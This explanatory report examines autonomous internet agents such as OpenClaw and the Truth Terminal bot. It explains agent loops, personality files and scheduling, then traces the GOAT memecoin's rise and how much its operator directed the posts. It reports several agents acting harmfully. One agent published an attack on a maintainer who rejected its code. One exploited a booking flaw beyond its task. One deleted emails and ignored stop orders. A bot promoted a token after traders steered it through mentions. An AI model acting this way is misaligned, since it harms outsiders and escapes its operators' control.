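# Autonomous internet agents that acted on outsiders' money and reputations

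## What is an autonomous internet agent, and what counts as human direction?

Software developers now use the word "agent" for a language model run inside a program that lets it take actions over many steps, such as posting a message, committing code or sending money. An autonomous internet agent does this online, often through its own accounts, without anyone checking each step. Its operator is the person who sets it up, gives it those accounts and keeps it running. The model provider is the company or group whose language model the agent uses. Much of the work operators give agents, such as watching an inbox or comparing flights, affects nobody else. But an agent with a public account can affect outsiders, people who neither run it nor agreed to deal with it.

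In October 2024 Truth Terminal, a bot on the social network X, promoted a crypto token called GOAT. In February 2026 a coding agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the attack as the agent's autonomous work. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that plausible but added that an operator can easily prompt a bot into such conduct while keeping full control of it. Whether an agent "did it by itself" depends on how the program works and where people can steer it.

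### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model only takes in text and returns text, so the program around it has to open web pages, post, and keep information from one call to the next. The agent MJ Rathbun appears to have run on OpenClaw, whose manual page *Agent loop* lists the loop's stages as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence.

When a message comes in, the program combines standing instructions, saved notes, the conversation so far and a list of tools into one long text, called the context. It sends the context to the model, which returns either an answer or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, such as searching the web for a phrase or running a command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model returns text with no tool request,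 then saves the record and stops.

An agent's apparent character and memory are text that the program feeds back into the model. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by a research group that has run several such agents, describes a few text files that give a model a lasting identity, a memory and a set of abilities. The Russian security magazine Xakep reports that OpenClaw keeps the memory in such files and in a small database on the operator's machine.

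A loop like this needs something to start it. If only a person's message can do so, the agent sits idle whenever the person is away. Scheduled tasks, which programmers call cron jobs after an old Unix utility, remove the limit. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes a built-in scheduler that stores jobs, wakes the agent at the set time and delivers the output to a chat channel, to another program or nowhere. An incoming e-mail can also trigger a run. The "nowhere" option deserves notice, because it means that an operator can have an agent act every hour and receive no report. (The manual now says "automations" and keeps "cron" as an alias. The control panel that Willison described on 1 February 2026, ten days before the attack on Shambaugh, already had a page for cron jobs.)

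Finally, an agent needs accounts. An operator registers a name on a site and gives the agent the password or access key, and the agent's posts then appear under that name. Kip, a harmless example, runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and has its own blog and an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Kip's *The Clawtributor* (2026), a post about the agent's contributions to OpenClaw, names its operator, Ben Welsh, at the bottom. Operators don't have to add such a line, and the operator of another agent, MJ Rathbun, did not.

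### A bot that posts and an agent with a command line

These parts can be combined into very different designs. Truth Terminal is closer to the simpler one, which produces only text for a social network. A program collects recent posts and replies, passes them to a model and gets back a draft. It may publish the draft at once, or put it in a queue where a person publishes it, discards it or asks for another. Readers of the account cannot tell whether a person reviews the drafts, and the operator can change this from one day to the next. A person who writes nothing still has strong control over the message if they choose which drafts to publish, for example by picking the angriest of ten.

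MJ Rathbun belongs to the other one. An OpenClaw agent runs on its operator's machine and acts through the command line, a text interface that can start almost any program. The tools Willison found in his own installation included ones for reading and editing files, running commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. Because the agent has the command line, it doesn't need a special tool for each kind of act. It can write an article, save it in a folder and upload it to a public website with the same commands a programmer would type, and no one has to see the draft first. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) notes that sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine, is off by default.

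### OpenClaw, its personality file and Moltbook

OpenClaw is free software. The developer Peter Steinberger began it in late November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages. Willison used the project's own history to trace its later names, which were CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot and, from 30 January 2026, OpenClaw. According to Xakep, the project dropped the name Clawdbot because of a legal threat from Anthropic, whose models are called Claude. The operator talks to the agent through a chat app. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the operator can switch between models from rival providers or use one that runs on their own computer.

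SOUL.md, a plain-English text file that sets the agent's personality, is the part of OpenClaw most relevant to human direction. The program adds it to the context in every normal session. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling it with tone, opinions, humour, boundaries and a default level of bluntness, and keeping operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md. The guide also provides a message that the operator can paste into the chat to have the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md, with instructions to take strong opinions, delete every rule that sounds corporate and call things out.

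A new agent starts with a default text file. Shambaugh quotes some of its lines, including "have opinions", "be resourceful before asking" and "This file is yours to evolve", an invitation to the agent to change the file. Since the operator and the agent can both edit it, the finished text alone does not show whether a line came from the operator, the agent or the developers who wrote the default.

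Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared alongside OpenClaw in early 2026. Its agents discussed consciousness and their owners, and some observers took these conversations at face value. Willison told the *New York Times* that most of it was "complete slop", with bots playing out science-fiction scenes from their training data, and he suspected that some people were telling their bots what to post. People do post there through agents or while posing as agents, and researchers have since tried to measure how much.

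Steinberger joined OpenAI on 15 February 2026, within three months of OpenClaw's first release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that the project would move to a foundation, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, and it did so in July. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the foundation is an American non-profit with paid staff, the code stays open, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. OpenAI is among the major donors.

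How many people use the software is harder to establish. The same announcement claims 4.5 million new agents a week, while TechSpot described a fading fashion at the end of August, with a smaller, more committed group of users. Both can be true, because a count of new agents doesn't show how many are still in use a month later. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* reports in its title that the writer has killed off more agents than Tamagotchis. Development has continued. Version 2.0 drew on 933 contributors, by OpenClaw's own count, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) followed in October.

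By then the large companies had copied the idea. Xataka lists personal agents from Google, Meta, Perplexity and Nvidia, and says Meta bought Moltbook. OpenAI's version, dots, runs around the clock on the company's servers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that the company opened it to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI says a dot checks with its user before important actions.

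### Some terms from open source and from crypto

An open-source project publishes its code and lets strangers propose changes. A contributor submits the altered code as a pull request, others comment on it, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or closes it. Maintainers are often volunteers, and reviewing takes time whether the code is good or bad. Many projects label a few easy tasks "good first issue" for newcomers to learn on. Shambaugh says he spent longer writing up one such task than he would have needed to do it himself. Kip's pull requests followed the usual process. By 17 September 2026, a maintainer had merged one of the agent's requests, a fix for long names that ran into the next column on a settings page, and four more were waiting. In its post, Kip traces the fix back to a screenshot but doesn't say who took it or who chose the task.

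A memecoin is a crypto token with no product or income behind it, so its price depends on attention. Holders keep tokens in a wallet, which consists of a public address and a secret key. Anyone can send tokens to the address without asking, but only someone with the key can send them on. Whoever has the key therefore controls a wallet that bears an agent's name. Market capitalisation is the last price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, and it can be far larger than the money holders could get out. For example, a token with a supply of one billion that trades at 10 cents has a market capitalisation of $100 million. Suppose all trading runs through a common type of automated pool, which sets prices so that the amount of tokens it holds multiplied by the amount of cash stays constant. If the pool holds 20 million of the tokens and $2 million in cash, a holder who sells it another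 20 million doubles its tokens and so halves its cash. The seller receives $1 million instead of the $2 million implied by the quoted price, and the price drops to 2.5 cents. If every holder sold and nobody bought, they would share a little under $2 million.

### Four forms of human direction

Human direction is what people contribute to an agent's act. They can configure the agent, prompt the act, approve it, or leave the agent running after learning what it did.

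Configuring an agent means choosing its model, writing its personality file, granting it accounts and tools, or setting its schedule. Accepting a default also counts. Configuration happens before the agent acts and applies to a whole class of acts. Every agent was configured by someone, so "by itself" can mean at most that nobody prompted or approved the act.

A person prompts an act by asking for it, in whatever words. Asking only for a goal does not prompt every act the agent takes to reach it. When an Australian man told his OpenClaw agent to book him a gym class, the agent found a flaw in the booking system and used it to move him up the waiting list. He had prompted a booking, and TechSpot calls the rest unprompted. The person who prompts an act also doesn't have to be the agent's operator. Xakep reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, manually checked a few dozen OpenClaw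 installations reachable over the internet and found eight with no protection, where any stranger could have issued commands.

Approval means that a person sees a proposed act beforehand and allows it. It matters whether the program enforces this requirement or the model only has it as an instruction in its context. Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user whose posts Willison reproduces, told her agent to suggest which e-mails to delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program condenses older parts of the conversation to fit the model's size limit. The condensed version left out her instruction, and the agent started deleting e-mails. It did not stop when she ordered it to from her phone, and she had to run to the computer. When Willison tried a remote-control feature of Claude Code,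 Anthropic's coding agent, that same week, the program itself held back every new action until he approved it, a check that does not depend on what remains in the model's context.

The fourth form, leaving the agent running, requires the operator to know what the agent has done. If she sends all output "nowhere", never looks, and knows nothing about an act, she has not tolerated it. Her decision not to look is part of how she configured the agent.

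An invented example shows how the forms combine. Dana sets up an agent to write about food in her town. She gives it an account on a review site and access to her e-mail, writes "never soften a verdict" in its personality file, and schedules a job that tells it at eight each evening to read the day's messages and post something worth reading. One night the agent finds her complaint to a friend about cold soup and posts a one-star review, which falsely adds that the kitchen was dirty. Dana did not ask for the review or see it before it went up, but she had set up the account, the harsh tone, the e-mail access and the evening job. Two days later the restaurant's owner writes to her. She finds it funny and changes nothing, and the agent later posts a second review of the same restaurant. She did not prompt that one either, but the false review is still up because she left it there, and the second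 exists because she let the agent continue when she knew what it had done.

Small changes to the story would change the form of human direction. If Dana had typed "that place was awful, let them know", she would have prompted the review without writing any of it. If her personality file had said "punish any restaurant that serves cold food", that would strictly speaking be only configuration, though an instruction that specific differs little from a prompt.

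The owner sees the same page in every version. Shambaugh argued similarly that a human prompt behind the attack on him would not change the situation, because the agent was willing to carry it out and the means now exist to do the same to thousands of people. A commenter on his post, "ag", replied that it matters a great deal who did it, because when that is unclear, people can pass off what they intended as a malfunction. Shambaugh is right about the damage, but the commenter has the stronger argument about blame, since ordering the review would be quite different from finding out about it on the third day and laughing. The chat transcript, the list of scheduled jobs and any earlier versions of the personality file would show which of these Dana did, but they are all on Dana's computer.

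## How did a chatbot's posts send a memecoin's price up?

Truth Terminal came out of Infinite Backrooms, an experiment that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer, launched in March 2024. In it, two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, talked to each other with no person taking part. Unchained, a crypto news site, reports that Ayrey told them to treat the exchange as a computer's command line and explore without limits. In one conversation, the copies made up a mock religion around Goatse, a 1999 shock site known for an obscene picture of a naked man.

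Language models produce prophecy quite readily once someone has set the scene for it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations with the same Claude model. In one, held the day after Infinite Backrooms opened, Shanahan had the model play the command line of an imaginary, godlike computer. When he invoked Maitreya, the future Buddha, the model answered as Maitreya, in verse that resembles scripture. The paper traces such imagery to religious texts, science fiction and the posts of small online communities. The Goatse religion probably came about in much the same way, from cruder material.

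On 20 April Ayrey published a mock-academic paper about it, *When AIs Play God(se)*, which he had drafted with Claude. Blockworks' timeline of the affair, *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, gives the paper's setting as the Department of Divine Shitposting at the University of Unbridled Speculation and calls the religion the Goatse Gospel. Ayrey then trained another model on the conversations and the paper, and gave it an account on X on 17 June.

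By October that model was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen text. Ayrey had chosen text full of Goatse, so the bot unsurprisingly kept returning to the subject. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* dates the bot's first Goatse post on X to 7 July, and over the rest of the summer the bot kept posting about a coming "goatse singularity".

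### Andreessen's $50,000

The account had a few dozen followers when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), began to follow it, joke with it and flatter it in public. On 9 July the bot posted that it needed a grant to pay for its own processor, since its current set-up cost about $60 a month, and for further training. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, which he described as an unconditional research grant, and Ayrey confirmed that it had arrived. Accounts of the exchange give different dates, from 8 to 11 July.

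International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* listed a token launch among the projects the money would help fund, so the idea that the bot might have a token was public three months before anyone minted GOAT. Anyone who wanted to make one knew the bot had a wallet, a fixed theme and a famous patron. By October it also had 113,000 followers.

### An anonymous user mints the token

On 10 October the bot posted that "Goatseus Maximus will fulfill the prophecies of the ancient memeers" and that it would keep writing about him until he existed. A few hours later, someone using a wallet whose address begins with EZX7c created a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) on pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a memecoin on the Solana blockchain in minutes. Launching GOAT cost under $2, according to CoinDesk. Several X users then replied to the bot's post with the token's address and the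 words "Manifestation complete".

Ayrey also told the bot about the memecoin. According to Unchained, he wrote, "Apparently you've goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin." Reckless crypto traders call themselves "degens", short for "degenerates". The bot replied approvingly, encouraged them to build a Goatse metaverse next, and promised to buy a virtual house there. On 11 October it wrote, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana."

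Ayrey's message did not ask for an endorsement, but it did introduce the coin to a bot that responds to whatever people send it. The Information's claim that the bot hyped the coin unprompted by Ayrey is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Holders also tagged the account repeatedly, and the bot started to answer them. CoinDesk writes that their posts went into its training data, though a bot can respond to a tag without retraining if the program adds the tag to its context. Ayrey also said in July that he approved each of the bot's posts before publication.

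Many people nonetheless came away believing that the bot had created the token. The transcript site Glasp's summary of a16z's video *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024) says that an AI bot created a coin worth $300 million. But *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a16z's own page for its podcast episode, attributes GOAT to an anonymous developer. Shanahan and Singler likewise say that an anonymous pump.fun user made the coin and the bot endorsed it afterwards. The confusion may come from the token's description on pump.fun, where whoever launched it called it "the first meme created by @Truth_Terminal", though the bot created at most the meme and not the token. The Substack newsletter amistrongeryet also points out that the bot could only post on Twitter (now X) and had no way to open an account on a crypto site.

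### From post to price

Pump.fun, which takes a 1% fee on each trade, sells new tokens itself. It sets the price with a formula that traders call a bonding curve, based on how much people have bought so far. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes the curve as strictly increasing and convex, so each purchase raises the price, and by larger steps as buying continues. Once the price has quadrupled, the money that first bought 100 tokens buys only 25. Early buyers therefore have a strong reason to bring in later ones, and tagging an account with 113,000 followers is free.

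Few tokens launched on Pump.fun "graduate", which means attracting enough buying to leave the curve for an open exchange. Kamat's (2026) *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* re-examines an earlier count in which only 0.198% of those launches, about one in 500, graduated within 24 hours. News sites and exchange blogs had repeated that figure widely. It is at best a rough guide to the odds in October 2024, but GOAT clearly beat them.

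The table shows GOAT's price and market capitalisation from that point on. Most of the October 2024 figures come from news reports. The first day's low, the peak and the 2026 values come from price trackers (CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*, CryptoRank's *Goatseus Maximus*, Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*) and a market note by Bannon (2026), *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Trading Down 22.4% Over Last 7 Days*. The supply is almost exactly one billion tokens, so a price of one cent means a market capitalisation of $10 million. Where a source gives only one of the two numbers, the other is calculated from it and marked "about".

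| Date | Price of one GOAT | Market capitalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, first day's low | $0.0000195 | about $19,500 | CoinMarketCap |
| 11 October 2024, before the endorsement | about $0.0018 | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| 16 October 2024, early high | about $0.35 | $346 million | Unchained |
| 16–17 October 2024 | about $0.27 | $268 million | Unchained |
| About 20 October 2024 | about $0.50 | over $500 million | The Information |
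| 17 November 2024, peak | $1.36 | $1.36 billion | CryptoRank |
| 9 June 2026 | $0.0132 | about $13 million | Bannon |
| 12 August 2026 | $0.0138 | $13.8 million | Delta |
| Late October 2026 | $0.0141 | $14.1 million | CoinGecko |

Other reports give figures in between. The post that made the story go viral outside crypto gave $150 million, and the Blockworks timeline gives $450 million. The price could fall by more than a fifth from one morning to the next day, so these figures could all have been right when they were written. The exchange Gemini, on its page *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Price*, calls GOAT the first pump.fun coin to pass $1 billion.

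The trackers' peak prices are within a cent of each other, but their lows differ more widely. CoinCheckup's *Goatseus Maximus* page lists a low of $0.0071 on 11 October, the first day of its record, and CoinGecko lists $0.0116. Both presumably began tracking the token later than CoinMarketCap, after the steepest part of the climb. The token's first-day price was not unusual for a memecoin. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of market manipulation that collected 31,811 memecoins, found a median price of about $0.000008 for those on Solana.

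### Why $268 million was not money

The trackers in that study take a token's price from automated trading pools, known as liquidity pools. A token without a pool has no listed price, and the study has economic data for only 65% of its coins. In mid-October, Unchained found $5.6 million in GOAT's two busiest pools on Raydium, a Solana exchange, when the token's market capitalisation was $268 million.

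Suppose that a single pool held all of the $5.6 million, half of it in SOL, Solana's own currency, and half in GOAT. This simplifies matters, because there were two pools and GOAT also traded elsewhere, and the sums below ignore fees. At 26.8 cents apiece, $2.8 million buys about 10.4 million GOAT, roughly 1% of the supply. If the pool is of the constant-product type described earlier and holds SOL worth R and a number T of tokens, then a person who sells it s more tokens receives

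R × s / (T + s)

and the price falls to (T / (T + s))² of what it was.

Suppose someone sells as much GOAT as the pool already holds (s = T). At the quoted price, those tokens are worth $2.8 million, but the seller gets $1.4 million. The price falls to a quarter of its previous level, 6.7 cents, and GOAT's market capitalisation falls with it from $268 million to $67 million. The sale pays out $1.4 million but removes $201 million of market capitalisation. Nobody receives the difference, because that money was never in the pool.

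Buying works the same way in reverse, so a few posts could raise the price a lot. To double the price, buyers have to raise the SOL in the pool by a factor of √2, from $2.8 million to about $3.96 million. That $1.16 million of new money would add $268 million to the market capitalisation. The real sum must have been larger, since traders who saw a higher price on Raydium would have bought the token on other exchanges and sold it on Raydium until the prices matched. Still, a token can be valued at $300 million when buyers have put in much less than that.

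Steve, who writes amistrongeryet, gives an extreme example with an imaginary Stevecoin. He issues 150,000,001 coins, sells one to a friend for a dollar, and is worth $150 million on paper. GOAT's valuation had more behind it, since about $120 million of the token changed hands in a day, though much of that was presumably the same tokens being traded repeatedly. People who sold while others were buying got real money, but not every holder could have done so. The 50 largest holders had 30.5% of the supply, worth about $82 million at the quoted price. If they had sold all of it into the pool from the earlier example with nobody buying, they would have shared $2.7 million.

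### Who held GOAT, and who gained

Ownership of GOAT was fairly spread out for a memecoin. Unchained counted about 20,000 holders in the first week. The ten largest holders had 10.1% of the tokens, according to Blockworks. For contrast, Unchained pointed to the token of World Liberty Financial, a crypto venture backed by Donald Trump, where ten addresses held more than 97%. These figures are based on wallets. One person can own dozens of wallets, and a single exchange wallet can hold the tokens of thousands of customers, so the figures don't establish the most that any one person held.

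The bot's account had published a wallet address, and on 12 October the wallet received more than 1.9 million GOAT, worth about $526,000 at the following week's prices. Whether the bot could spend the tokens depends on who held the wallet's key. Selling them all into the example's pool would have raised about $430,000 and lowered the price by 28%. Their quoted value was $2.6 million at the November peak and would be about $27,000 in late October 2026.

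The groups behind several other memecoins noticed the gift and sent their own tokens to the wallet, hoping the bot would mention their coin next. CoinDesk reported that these tokens were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In mid-October the bot was still mentioning only GOAT. Best of AI's *The promise and warning of Truth Terminal* (2024), which summarises an article from December, names Fartcoin as a second token linked to the bot.

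Ayrey also held some GOAT. He said that he had played no part in creating it and that he kept his holdings low so that greed would not take over his incentives. According to Blockworks, his wallet and the bot's together held about 0.3% of the supply, all of it received as gifts. That share was worth about $4 million at the November peak. Mike Solana wrote in *Slop World* that he was "pretty sure" Ayrey had become a millionaire. Ayrey may well have been one on paper for a while, but that isn't evidence that he sold any GOAT.

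For everybody else, gains and losses depended almost entirely on when they bought. Someone who bought at a market capitalisation of $1.8 million, just before the endorsement, and held for two years would still have almost eight times their money. Someone who bought at $268 million, less than a week later, would have lost about 95% of it, and a buyer at the peak 99%. GOAT passed its latest value, $14 million, within days of its launch, so most people who bought it after reading about it and kept it have lost money. A memecoin has no income, so the early sellers' money came from people who bought later, minus exchange fees.

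The price series doesn't show how many people bought at each level or how much they lost in total. A 2026 copy of the CoinMarketCap page lists 75,900 holders, nearly four times the number in the first week, at a price of less than two cents. This suggests that tens of thousands of wallets acquired tokens as the price rose or fell and still hold them. Some of their owners surely knew they were gambling on a joke and could afford to lose the money.

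### Copycats and a stolen account

Someone also launched a second token with the same name and ticker as Goatseus Maximus. CoinMarketCap's page *Goatseus Maximus (goatseusmaximuseth.lol) price* lists the copy's lowest price on 13 October 2024 and its highest, about 2,000 times higher, on 24 October. If its makers reported the supply correctly, its market capitalisation peaked at about $16 million. It has since lost 99.56% of its value, and about 3,500 wallets still hold it. Some buyers may have thought they were getting the token from the news. Others may have known it was a copy and hoped the name would push up its price, as it did for eleven days.

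In a more direct fraud, somebody took over Ayrey's personal X account, not the bot's, on 29 October and announced a token called Infinite Backrooms (IB) at 01:50 UTC. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal Creators X Hacked* reports that the wallet that had created the token bought 124.6 million IB for $38,400 and sold them within 45 minutes, for a gain of $602,500. IB's market capitalisation reached $25 million. The price then fell by 98%, according to *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token* (Thuo, 2024).

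The two reports give the same date and peak, and roughly the same takings. How the thief got in is less certain. Thuo, writing the same day, blames a SIM swap, in which a fraudster gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card and so receives the security codes for the victim's accounts. That early explanation may not have held up. The $602,500 came from people who believed they were buying a token from Ayrey.

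### How much of the rise was the bot's doing?

The timing suggests that the bot's posts helped raise GOAT's price. The coin, which took its name from one of those posts, rose in market value from $1.8 million to about $300 million in the five days after the bot endorsed it. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* attributes the demand partly to the bot's skill at grabbing attention. A speaker in a16z's video attributes all of it to "the marketing of an AI bot".

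The bot's posts can't account for all of the rise, if only because the bot owed much of its audience to Andreessen. Traders also used his name to promote GOAT, calling it the first token with both venture capital behind it and an AI's endorsement, although his money had gone to the bot in July and none had gone into the token. When he wrote that he had nothing to do with GOAT and owned none, they took even this as good news. A trader known as Ansem asked him in reply whether he understood how high crypto people can take such things.

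Celebrities had promoted tokens before GOAT. *PoliFi Tokens and the Trump Effect* (2025) cites research by White and Wilkoff showing that celebrity endorsements helped crypto projects meet higher fundraising goals. They studied initial coin offerings, in which a project sells tokens meant to have a use, such as paying fees on its platform, so the result applies only loosely to a joke coin. Still, it makes the GOAT rally look more like the effect of a celebrity endorsement, with the chatbot as the celebrity, than of a new power of AI.

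Press coverage is a less likely cause of the first week's rise. GOAT was already worth about $300 million when CoinDesk and Unchained wrote about it, and they did so because its price had gone up. News coverage could well have contributed to the climb to a peak of $1.36 billion a month later, as could the general rise in crypto prices after the American election of 5 November. The bot's endorsement was five weeks old by the peak and is unlikely to account for the last few hundred million dollars.

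A more basic objection, from amistrongeryet, is that the affair is a story about crypto and not about AI. People in one corner of the internet found a bot funny and put money into it for fun, and the AI neither planned anything nor manipulated anyone. This seems right about the mechanics, since the bot wrote some posts and traders did the minting, tagging and buying. But it doesn't explain why traders picked this joke over thousands of others. Blockworks pointed out that buyers could tell themselves AI agents had been working up to this coin for months. Traders were buying the story that a machine had thought of the coin by itself, and that story could push the price up whether or not it was true. The same timeline calls the story only half true, because a person approved the posts.

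*Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), a paper by the builders of an AI agent called Zerebro, cites Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT as a demonstration that AI-generated stories can have tangible economic effects. It also presents Zerebro's link to Truth Terminal as a sign of Zerebro's potential.

The IB fraud is the closest comparison. A thief announced that token using Ayrey's name and the name of his project, and it reached $25 million in less than an hour. So a connection with the story was worth a good deal even without a post from the bot. GOAT reached more than ten times that amount, but over its first week, whereas the thief sold out in 45 minutes. A fairer test would take all the tokens that people sent to the bot's wallet that autumn and compare the prices of those it mentioned with those it ignored.

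## How much of Truth Terminal's conduct did people decide?

Whether Truth Terminal acted by itself depends largely on what Ayrey did. He described his part several times between July 2024 and March 2025, and the descriptions seem to contradict each other. Some are about who wrote the posts, and others are about who chose which ones to publish.

### What went into the model

Human prompts partly shaped the conversations in Infinite Backrooms. According to the online magazine Pirate Wires, which published *Slop World* in March 2025, Ayrey's prompting had immersed one of the two Claudes in talk of self-awareness and consciousness. The other played a computer, using a prompt that AI hobbyists were sharing at the time. The site collected about 9,000 conversations, and Ayrey said that in roughly a third of them the models drifted towards Hinduism, Taoism or Buddhism. The Goatse religion came from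 just one conversation, but he thought it was "quite a sticky meme" and wrote his mock paper about it. In a post of 21 October 2024, which IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* reproduces, he said the idea got into the later model "via my process of writing a shitpost of a research paper".

Ayrey originally wanted that later model to talk the way he did and keep Claude company in his place, and he trained it on his own exchanges with Claude. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, identifies the underlying model as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Ayrey put the training text at "maybe 500 megabytes". If that was plain English, it was about 80 million words, far more than one man types to a chatbot in a few months, so the models presumably wrote most of it.

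Then he made a mistake in the code. As Pirate Wires tells it, the program oversampled the messages that had made Claude refuse a request, such as one for Minion memes about Goatse. Oversampling means that some examples go into the training set more often than they occurred. Suppose that Claude refused 50 requests in 1,000 exchanges. If the code copies each of those 50 exchanges 19 times, they make up half of the training set instead of a twentieth. Ayrey had hoped for a model with his curiosity and self-reflection. He got one that wrote like the teenager who used to troll people in World of Warcraft. (The magazine dates this to a July morning, but the account's first post is from 17 June. Either the month is wrong or the July model replaced an earlier one.)

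Goatse probably entered the model in two ways, through the paper and through Ayrey's own refused requests, which the error multiplied. Ayrey chose the texts, though nobody chose their proportions. But before the public saw the model, he switched it on, found it funny and badly behaved, and gave it an account on X. He told Agnew that it had persuaded him to act for it "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". That may be an honest description of how it felt, but he still made the decision himself.

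### Traders worked out how to prompt it

Strangers had a financial reason to talk to the bot well before October. In July, while it was asking Andreessen for money, the bot proposed a token that only people who had engaged a certain amount with its account could buy. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users started "farming" interactions with it in case the token appeared. The farming slowly died down until GOAT came out and its holders began tagging the account.

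A complaint by Ayrey shows how much these tags mattered. After some users had raised concerns, he wrote that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how mentions worked. GOAT was worth about $19 million then, so this was probably within a few days of the endorsement. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so the same context can continue in many ways, and each continuation is a branch. When most of the messages in the context are about a token, most of the continuations will be too. The traders had no access to Ayrey's computer, but they didn't need it because the program fed their messages to the model.

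They also got more inventive. According to Pirate Wires, the bot once posted about a token because an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave.

Ayrey's own message, in which he told the bot it had "goaded the degens" into making a coin, is less likely to have prompted the bot's full endorsement, although Unchained places the message before it. The bot had also written on 10 October that Goatseus Maximus was "a great meme" which it was "happy to see take off", and it isn't certain whether that post or Ayrey's message came first. Ayrey didn't ask the bot to do anything, and traders were already sending it the token's address, so it would almost certainly have come across the coin without him. His teasing tone may have encouraged the endorsement, since models tend to respond cheerfully to cheerful messages about their own success.

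CoinDesk's word for the endorsement, "baited", is more apt than The Information's "unprompted". It agrees with Ayrey's account in Know Your Meme, where he says that someone tagged the bot with the coin and the bot then decided to promote it. The people who prompted it were outsiders to the project with money in the token, which is unusual because outsiders are the ones hurt in most of the cases people worry about.

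### Did Ayrey approve the posts?

The press was divided on how much people decided. Horowitz and Andreessen said that the bot was autonomous and generated its posts independently. Blockworks called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". Squiffs opened by claiming that artificial intelligence controlled the profile entirely, but ended by quoting Ayrey's complaint about the branches, which only someone looking at the drafts could have made.

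Ayrey's dated statements are better evidence than any of these descriptions. Know Your Meme and IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*, an article written after Andreessen's grant, cover the summer. *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*, Ettinger's report for the Daily Dot, an internet culture site, covers mid-October.

| When | Ayrey's part in posting | Source |
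|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "there's no unsupervised posting yet" | Know Your Meme |
| Summer 2024 | Approves the posts and decides whom the bot interacts with | IBM |
| Mid-October 2024 | Has the log-ins but says he doesn't post; watches in real time; has deleted two posts | Ettinger |
| 21 October 2024 | The bot writes its tweets without his intervention | IQ.wiki |
| After GOAT's rise | "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions" | Agnew |
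| March 2025 | There is "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" | Pirate Wires |

The row for 21 October seems to conflict with the others, but it fits them if "writes" means only that the words come from the model. Someone can write none of an account's posts and still decide which ones appear. Ayrey had drawn much the same distinction in July, when he said that he approved the posts but that the thinking and the replies were the bot's own. Readers who took "without his intervention" to mean that nobody was choosing the posts would have been misled, whether or not Ayrey intended it.

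The two deletions are harder to explain if Ayrey approved every post. Both posts contained the Goatse image, and he deleted them after they had gone up. Perhaps he approved them and then changed his mind, or perhaps some posts were reaching the account without his approval by then. The "yet" in his July statement suggests that he meant to loosen the supervision at some point. He may have done so for replies in particular, since the bot was getting far more mentions than one person could comfortably handle. But the two later statements both describe a person choosing, and there is no mention in any of the six that he had stopped.

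None of them specifically addresses the 11 October post either. Ayrey most likely picked the endorsement from several drafts, or at least let it through when he could have held it back. A record of the drafts the model produced that day, showing which were posted and when, would settle the question.

### One post out of ten

A person can do a lot to shape what a machine publishes just by choosing among its drafts. Suppose a model writes ten drafts every evening and its operator publishes one. On average, one draft in ten mentions a coin, and the rest are about loneliness, farts and the end of the world.

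If the operator picks at random, a tenth of the posts mention a coin. If she likes coins and publishes a coin draft whenever there is one, the share is the chance that at least one of the ten drafts qualifies:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So coins now turn up in about two posts out of three. If the operator dislikes coins, they practically never appear, because she would post about one only if all ten drafts that evening mentioned coins. The same model wrote every word in both cases, yet one operator's followers see a gloomy comedian while the other's see a coin promoter. Either group could quote the account at length to prove that the model is like that.

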